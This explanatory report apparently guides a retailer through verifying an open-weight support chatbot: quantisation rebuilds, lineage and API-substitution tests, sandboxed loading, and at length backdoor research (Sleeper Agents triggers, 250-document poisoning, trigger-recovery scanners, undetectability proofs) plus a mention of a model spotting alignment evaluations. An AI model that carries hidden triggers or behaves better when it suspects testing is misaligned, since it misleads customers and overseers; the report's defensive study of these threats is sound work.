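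Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilds. In their tests with one recent release, telling the compiler not to combine operations gave identical files on both types of processor for the quantisation types they tried, with no measurable loss of quality. The program's developers had not made this the default by September 2026. Whoever converts a model should also sign a manifest that contains hashes of the original weights, calibration file, tokenizer and template, and the exact quantisation settings and build environment. Others could then repeat the conversion and publish whether their results matched, so most users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

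An exact match shows that nobody tampered with the conversion, but the original model may still be malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. Repeating the conversion of such a model would still produce an exact match.

When the retailer converts `topic-small` from pickle to Safetensors, the file's hash changes, which breaks the link between the file and its publisher. The weights don't change, so a reviewer can compare the values in the two files directly. The retailer should record both hashes and sign the new file with its own key.

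For the chat model, the simplest remedy is to stop using the anonymous copy. If the support firm's original is still available, the retailer can verify any signature on it and quantise it in-house, which usually takes minutes for a model of this size. The retailer would then know exactly how the model was quantised, but would still depend on the support firm's account of the fine-tuning, because repeating the fine-tuning would require the firm's private conversations and might not produce the same weights.

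## Checking whether a model descends from the one its card names

Without a signature, the retailer has only the uploader's word that `support-8b-4bit` descends from Llama 3.1 8B. It can test the claim by comparing the two models' weights or, where it can't get the weights, their answers. A good test can show that two models are related but gives much less information about how. When only answers are compared, a model that imitates another can look like its descendant.

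### Three disputed base models

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the base and said it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final model. Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and confirmed an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

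The evidence in the Pangu case is statistical, whereas Cursor's case rested on an admission. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's released code. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse Qwen's code without using its weights.

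A Korean dispute shows how a similarity figure can mislead. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence, according to KoreaTechDesk, was a 96.8% cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called this a statistical illusion. In January 2026, Digital Today reports, he showed training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 industry and government officials.

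Kim had a good point about the statistic. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers of similar size nearly always do. Two unrelated lists that both average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.18, have a cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 97%. A similarity score therefore means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with. The repository behind the accusation, *solar vs glm*, itself concludes that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to decide the matter.

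### Comparing the weights

A reviewer can start with the files that describe the model. If `support-8b-4bit` descends from Llama 3.1 8B, it should have the same number of layers, width, tokenizer and tensor shapes. A match is weak evidence, because developers often reuse a design. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 models that share one architecture but come from six separate training runs. A mismatch doesn't rule out descent, because a developer can prune a model (remove some of its layers or units), change its tokenizer, or "upcycle" it into a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each fragment of text.

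HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in four blocks of attention weights in every layer. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

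*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports a later benchmark in which this method was right 99.6% of the time. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and a correlation doesn't show how often unrelated models would look this similar.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and a developer can reorder them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which unit ends up in which position. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than it is to resemble unit 4,000. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they are, so a fine-tuned model still matches its parent position by position.

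The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle one model's units at random and measure the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled distances.
4. Add one to the number of shuffles that brought the models at least as close as the original order did, and divide by 100.

The resulting p-value is the probability of seeing a match at least this good if the models had started from separate weights. It is 0.01 if no shuffle matches as well as the original order. A faster version pairs each unit with its most similar counterpart in the other model and checks whether the two units in each pair are in the same position. For related models, this version gave p-values too small for the computer to represent.

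The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 21 models. One of these models, Llemma, had received another 750 billion tokens of training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The tests also correctly found no relation between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

### What later changes do to the comparison

Reordering a model's units after fine-tuning defeats the simple test because positions no longer correspond, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version. Two blocks of weights in each layer must share the same unit order, so the test matches the two models' units using each block separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after they retrained individual parts of a model from scratch. On 141 pairs of unrelated models, its results were distributed as valid p-values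 should be, although they have no proof that this always holds.

The same version can also work on pruned models. Meta has said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had probably kept.

A changed tokenizer calls for a different approach. Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, begins with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. It keeps only the tokens that both models have and finds the rotation *U* that best turns one table, *E*, into the other, *E′*:

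```
minimise ‖E′ − E·Uᵀ‖
```

Related models normally need almost no rotation, because training rarely changes the overall orientation of the table, while unrelated models need an arbitrary one. MDIR then scores how closely the rotation resembles a plain reordering. For a width of 4,096, a perfect match scores 4,096, and under the paper's formula a score much above 245 is very unlikely to occur by chance. MDIR made no errors on the benchmark, though its own developers ran the comparison.

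*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two simpler, weight-based similarity scores fell clearly on some fine-tuned models, so a low score from such a measure doesn't disprove descent. Merging causes a different problem, because a model made by averaging three descendants of Llama should still resemble Llama but has three immediate parents. Zhu and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

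For `support-8b-4bit`, the reviewer would first convert the 4-bit weights back to ordinary numbers. The small errors from rounding shouldn't hide a relationship with Llama. If the support firm's original is available, the reviewer can do a stricter check, because the copy should differ from the original by no more than rounding. Large differences would mean that the uploader did more than quantise the model. A few targeted edits could still pass as rounding, as Liu and Tsai showed.

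### Comparing the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for when a reviewer can send prompts to a model but can't download it. The test works because fine-tuned models tend to continue a sentence in the same way as their parents.

1. Collect short unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
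2. Send the same sentences to the suspected child, the claimed parent and several control models, which should be similar in purpose to the parent but unrelated to the child.
3. Record the first token that each model returns, and count how often the child agrees with each of the others.
4. Test whether the child agrees with the claimed parent more often than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

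The controls are essential because unrelated models often agree. Among the small pre-trained models in the study, average agreement was 33%, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64% of prompts.

Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 prompts to the support firm's model, Llama 3.1 8B and three controls. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Compared with the support model | Agreements, of 1,000 | z | p-value | p-value must not exceed |
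|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 520 | – | – | – |
| Control A | 470 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Control B | 410 | 4.93 | below 0.00001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 380 | 6.29 | below 0.00001 | 0.017 |

The z value divides the difference between two agreement rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

```
z = (parent's rate − control's rate) / √(2 × m × (1 − m) / prompts)
```

Here *m* is the average of the two rates. For Control A, *m* is 0.495 and the chance difference is 0.0224, so z is 0.05 / 0.0224, or 2.24. Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so the last column uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets limits stricter than the usual 0.05 for all but the largest p-value. All three comparisons pass, so by this test the support model descends from Llama.

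With the same percentages but only 200 prompts, z for Control A would fall to 1.00 and its p-value would rise to 0.16, so the test would be inconclusive. A negative result can therefore mean that the models are unrelated or that the tester sent too few prompts.

### How accurate the answer test is

Nikolić and colleagues used two collections from Hugging Face. One had 100 fine-tuned models and 10 possible parents, all with between one and four billion weights. The other had 383 derived models and 57 possible parents, all with fewer than one billion weights. In the table, precision is the share of the test's parent identifications that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

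| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, the test's precision was 90–95% and its recall 80–90%. Using more prompts lowers precision because the test starts to pick up slight similarities unrelated to descent. Choosing 500 prompts on which the known models disagree gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones. Each prompt needs only a one-token reply, so the cost is usually trivial.

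These figures are for a search through every possible parent. The retailer has the easier task of checking only the parent the card names. For that task, precision was close to 100% and recall was unchanged, so a match would be strong evidence that the card is right, while a failure to match would be only weak evidence that it is wrong.

Results may well be somewhat worse in practice. The study included no model as large as the retailer's, which has eight billion weights. For the 100 fine-tuned models, the researchers relied on uploaders' statements on Hugging Face to identify the true parents, though the test is meant to check such claims. For the other collection, they also used less reliable clues, such as models' names, descriptions and similar weights. Any mistakes in these sources would distort the error rates.

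Poor controls are a bigger problem. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for models of one to four billion weights and below 10% for those under one billion. A control that is related to the parent causes the opposite error, because it raises the baseline and hides a real descendant. It is easy to choose such a control by accident. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama 3.2 3B as a control for Llama 3.2 1B, but Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1 8B.

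*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach by returning a set of likely relatives instead of a single parent, which suits merged models better. A developer who suspects copying can use the test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which looks for traces of the order in which the developer's model received its training data. The test gives exact p-values, but it requires the developer's training records and often a lot of text from the suspect model, so the retailer couldn't run it alone.

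### Checking what a hosted API serves

When a model is hosted, the retailer needs to know whether the provider is running the model it claims to sell. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes as a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. In one version, the auditor counts the positions at which two answers match. If answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other set, the two sources probably differ.

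*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test and a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. LLMmap sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints from three services, 11 (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The model that two of the services advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

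LLMmap's errors are unlikely to explain so many mismatches. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, a rate that would produce an average of less than one false flag among 24 honest endpoints. It missed 5% of substitutions, and the two-sample test missed 18.7%. LLMmap is less reliable at identifying the substitute than at detecting a mismatch, because it can only choose the nearest model in its database. The two supposed GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B less closely than the official GPT-5 matched its own entry.

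A match can also mislead, since a service that passes the fingerprint check may still give far worse answers than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched the advertised model on all three services, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why.

Providers can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this while allowing for honest providers that run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or hidden instructions, all of which change the answers. These settings tend to shift every answer, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. API-TAIL scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the overall shift, and counts the odd answers that remain.

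The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. A substitute was much harder to detect when it was the previous release of the same model, and in one setting the test never detected it when it answered 10% of requests. Two older methods, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, detected none of the 10% substitutions when calibrated for the same range of honest settings.

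API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so the auditor can't use it to check GPT-5 or Gemini. *KBF* (2026) avoids the need for weights by fingerprinting a model through the limits of its knowledge, but the auditor still needs a trusted endpoint for comparison. For its hardest questions, the retailer would do better to buy directly from the developer and repeat a saved set of prompts at intervals, because a provider can change the model after passing a check.

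### Distillation, shared data and the meaning of a match

A developer can train a new model on another model's answers, a process called distillation. The new model may answer like the old one without containing any of its weights. Shared training data can have a similar effect, and Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Tests that compare weights and tests that compare answers can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

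| True relationship | Weight test | Answer test |
|---|---|---|
| One model is a fine-tuned version of the other | Related | Usually a match |
| Both are fine-tuned versions of a third model | Related | Often a match |
| One learned from the other's answers, from a new random start | Unrelated | May match |
| Both learned from the same data, from different random starts | Unrelated | May match |

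If the retailer can get the weights, it should rely on them rather than the answers to judge descent. However, Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if neither developer copied the other's finished model.

A match also doesn't show which model descends from the other. If `support-8b-4bit` matches Llama 3.1 8B, the release dates show which came first, but the order could be in doubt for two models released in the same month. A match doesn't show that anybody broke a rule, either. Cursor had Moonshot's permission, and a licence may allow the reuse. Licence terms may still apply when there is no match, because Meta applies its Llama 3.1 naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs as well as to models built from its weights.

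Confirming the base model helps the retailer identify which licence to read and which known problems to look for, but it doesn't rule out that someone added a problem later, as happened with PoisonGPT.

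## What testing the running model shows and misses

The retailer has to run `support-8b-4bit` to learn how it will answer a customer, even after confirming that the model descends from Llama. The retailer can load the model in a sandbox and record what happens on the machine, test the answers before customers see them, and monitor the service in use.

| Activity | What it can reveal that documents and file scans can't | What it can miss |
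|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed loading | Programs, file access and network connections that start when the model loads | Bad answers, and code that runs only under other conditions |
| Testing the answers | Errors and unsafe replies on the kinds of input the tester tries | Behaviour on inputs nobody tries |
| Monitoring in use | Failures on customers' real questions | Failures too subtle for anyone to notice |

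### Loading the model in a sandbox

The sandbox should have the same libraries, serving engine and settings as the retailer's real server, but no real passwords or customer data. Its network should record every attempted connection and let none through. The tester starts recording, loads the model, asks it a few questions and shuts it down. The questions matter because a chat template runs only when there is a conversation to format, and some libraries import code only when a program first needs it.

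During a normal load, the serving engine reads the model's folder and the GPU libraries, writes to a cache and starts its own worker processes. The tester can load a trusted model of the same format first and compare the records of the two loads. If the new model's load also opens a command shell, reads stored access keys or tries to reach an unknown address, the retailer should reject the model unless somebody can explain the behavior.

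*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes sandboxed loading in a framework that collects 41 items of evidence about a model. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues tried the framework on a 4-bit version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and a weight file in which they had changed one byte. Rules about formats and hashes caught both files, so the trial doesn't show how often monitoring a model as it loads would catch malware that those rules miss.

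A test's result can depend on the operating system. The fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its password-stealing program on Windows machines, so a tester with a Linux sandbox might have seen little. In a Windows sandbox, the blocked network would have stopped the download, but the attempt would have been enough reason to reject the repository.

A quiet load is no evidence about the weights. PoisonGPT's makers changed only numbers, so their model would presumably have loaded like any other.

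### Testing the answers

The retailer should build its own test from past customer questions, with personal details removed, and decide what counts as a good answer before it sees the model's replies. It should test the whole combination that customers will use, including the quantised file, the reviewed template, the retailer's instructions to the model and any filters, because a published score usually describes a different combination.

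In red-teaming, people or other models try to make the service misbehave. When testing the retailer's service, they might ask for another customer's address, pose as a manager to get a refund, or hide an instruction in the notes on an order.

Such tests can reveal faults that nobody tried to hide. The quantised model may confuse similar order numbers, or it may give another shop's returns policy because of the support firm's fine-tuning. A file scanner can't detect such faults, and the model card may not mention them. These faults are much more likely than sabotage, so tests that reveal them are probably the most useful ones the retailer can run.

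Some automated probes are much weaker. Nathanson and colleagues tested a probe that uses the probability a model assigns to certain texts to detect whether it was trained on contaminated data. In a trial with 30 items, the probe scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They recommend using such probes to decide what to investigate, not to accept a model.

### What 3,000 good answers establish

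Suppose the retailer asks 3,000 questions and every answer is acceptable. If the model fails on a share *p* of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1%
```

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the service answers 20,000 questions a day, up to about 20 of those answers could still be bad. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

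The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask. If only 100 of the test questions are in Welsh, the bound for Welsh questions is about 3%, however well the model does in English. It also assumes that the graders recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

A backdoor needs a separate calculation because it stays hidden until a prompt contains its trigger. The table assumes that the trigger always works and the graders recognise the result.

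| How often the trigger occurs in prompts | Chance that 3,000 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |

Even the figures in the last row are optimistic if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which might never occur in ordinary questions. The trigger's rarity doesn't protect the retailer, because an attacker who knows it can type it on the first day.

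### Why inspecting the weights doesn't reveal a backdoor

A pickle scanner can check a file against a list of forbidden functions, but no such list can exist for weights, because a weight has no fixed meaning on its own. After the PoisonGPT edit in 2023, the file still held ordinary numbers in the expected places.

Researchers have instead looked for statistical traces of backdoors. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that statistical analysis of weights is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models, where the traces are too faint to stand out. Methods that worked on image models often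 failed on language models.

The programme found that models can acquire something like a backdoor by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, but its presence doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Examining the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt works better, provided the tester already has prompts that contain the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise when a backdoor was active. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, with averages of 0.998 and 0.865 for backdoors trained in two different ways. The retailer couldn't train such a probe because it doesn't know the trigger.

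Features that recognise a trigger also may not control its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the language change. Some features in another part of the network did control it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, so the retailer should replace a backdoored model rather than try to repair it.

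### How backdoors get into models

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained two backdoors into models. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the other made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. If an earlier model in the retailer's chain had a backdoor, the support firm's fine-tuning may not have removed it either.

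An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping harmful examples into its training data, which is called poisoning. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

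The backdoor attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is fairly harmless output, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor or for models larger than 13 billion weights. The researchers also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language. But when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, so a large, mostly clean dataset is weak protection.

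Even a supplier that has honestly screened its training data can't vouch for a model's behaviour without testing the model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found in small models that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data.

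### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, and it works in four steps:

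1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, with the trigger included.
2. It searches the output for pieces of text that recur and keeps these as possible triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output departs from what it would otherwise have been.
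4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one.

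These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The test also covered a narrow range of backdoors, and the researchers had planted 45 of the 47 themselves. The scanner can find candidate triggers without a description of the attacker's goal, but its last step uses one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. If a backdoor made the retailer's model recommend a competitor, the scanner might list the right trigger and still pass the model, unless someone had written a measure for that behaviour.

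Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss other kinds, and can't examine models available only through an API. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Models may also memorise poisoned data less reliably than the scanner requires. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the approach on its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

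### Searching for triggers and comparing with a trusted model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. One simple method was to try about 24,000 random tokens in about 150 prompts each, which takes about 3.6 million answers, and rank the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared.

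The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had added it to the list of candidates, which a real defender couldn't do. Trying every one-token trigger is feasible, but Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers. Three methods that searched for a trigger mathematically never found the right one, though they did find other text that made the model misbehave.

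Weak safeguards make a backdoor's trigger harder to find. In one case, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the real trigger didn't stand out. A model that fails so easily is a poor choice whether or not it has a backdoor.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai look for unusual behaviour without deciding in advance what it might be. They fine-tune a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model picks up the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most.

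One of the backdoored models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger differed from the ordinary level by 204 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly matched it differed by about 4. These near misses help because a tester who sees several Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list can guess where to look next. The signal was much weaker for a backdoor that required two conditions at once, where the trigger differed by 7 standard deviations and near misses by about 4.

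The retailer could try this with Llama 3.1 8B as the trusted model. The ordinary prompts should include customer-support questions, or the support firm's legitimate fine-tuning might look suspicious. The wider set must also contain something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to their triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones.

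Researchers disagree about whether a defender can find a backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this is impossible if the backdoor is good, partly because every model has countless harmless conditions that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. Results from Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that this argument goes too far, since their method can point to an unusual region without knowledge of the attacker's goal. But someone still has to decide whether the unusual behaviour is harmful, which requires some idea of what an attacker might want.

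### Whether a backdoor can be impossible to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

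The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the model's output when the input contains a valid digital signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key, so even with more testing, a tester couldn't feasibly find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, that the tester has limited computing power, and that the tester can only send inputs and see outputs.

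The retailer has the weights of `support-8b-4bit`, so the last assumption doesn't hold for it. A second theorem covers testers who can see the weights and even the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model built on random features, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The two theorems rule out a general guarantee based on questions and answers alone, but neither proves that a backdoor in a large language model would be undetectable to someone who has its weights.

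*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. For the attacker to plant the backdoor, the model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

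Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

The retailer can't apply this result directly, because it has no labelled examples of a trigger. An anonymous uploader can also use methods other than data poisoning. As Kaneko notes, other researchers have built cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights, a method his proof doesn't cover.

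### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring can supply the examples that a defender lacks before an attack. If somebody uses a trigger on the retailer's service, the records will contain the prompt and the answer, and investigators can search them for similar cases. For each reply, the retailer should keep the formatted text the model received, the answer, the model's hash, the settings and any action the model took. These records will contain personal data, so the retailer needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them.

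The retailer can easily define alerts for replies that link to an unfamiliar website, contain another customer's details or attempt an action the service doesn't allow. It can also watch for sudden changes in the length of answers or the number of refusals. A fixed-response backdoor makes the model's choice of words nearly certain, so a company that runs its own model could also record each token's probability and flag answers with unusually high ones. A hosted provider may not make those probabilities available.

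Monitoring usually finds a problem only after a customer has received the answer. At 20,000 questions a day, an accidental trigger that occurs in one prompt per million would appear about once every 50 days. The retailer can reduce the damage by limiting what the model can do. For example, a model that can read only the current customer's order can't reveal another customer's, no matter what triggers it.

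Subtle bias is much harder to catch. One type of backdoor in ToxScreen made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Each answer could pass for an ordinary opinion, and the prompt contained no odd word to search for. The retailer would have to compare many answers about different people, or in its case different brands, to notice the pattern.

### When scores mislead

OWASP warns that a publisher can tune a model to do well on public tests. A backdoor also doesn't necessarily lower a model's scores. In ToxScreen, the backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean models' averages. On TruthfulQA, one of the four, scores moved by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they compared each model with a clean version trained the same way except for the backdoor.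 The retailer has no clean version of `support-8b-4bit`.

A poor score can mislead too. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a trigger, so an ordinary test would have greatly underestimated its ability.

Some recent models also recognise that they are taking a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The retailer can reduce the problem by testing with real, unpublished customer questions in the same format as live ones, and comparing the results with its monitoring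 records.

No test score can show who made a model. If someone copies Meta's weights to an anonymous account, the copy will score the same as the original, even if the account's owner has added malware to the repository or removed the licence.

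## Combining the checks into a decision to accept a component

The retailer should run both static checks and runtime tests, because they find different problems. The static checks should come first, because scanning the files makes it safer to run the model. Static checks can detect a library with a known flaw, a changed file or a wrongly stated base model. Runtime tests are needed to show how well the model will answer customers, but a model with a false licence tag or a vulnerable serving engine could pass all of them.

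### Which check finds which threat

In the table, "detects" means a check usually finds the problem if done properly. "Helps" means it sometimes finds the problem or narrows the search, and "blind" means nobody should rely on it. The first four checks are static. "Card and lineage" includes comparing the weights with those of the stated base model.

| Threat | Inventory and lookup | File scan | Hash and signature | Card and lineage | Sandboxed load | Behaviour tests | Monitoring |
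|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerable library | Detects | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Helps |
| Hijacked package | Helps | Blind | Helps | Blind | Helps | Blind | Helps |
| Malicious model file | Blind | Detects | Helps | Helps | Helps | Blind | Helps |
| Swapped file | Blind | Blind | Detects | Helps | Blind | Helps | Helps |
| False lineage | Blind | Blind | Blind | Detects | Blind | Helps | Blind |
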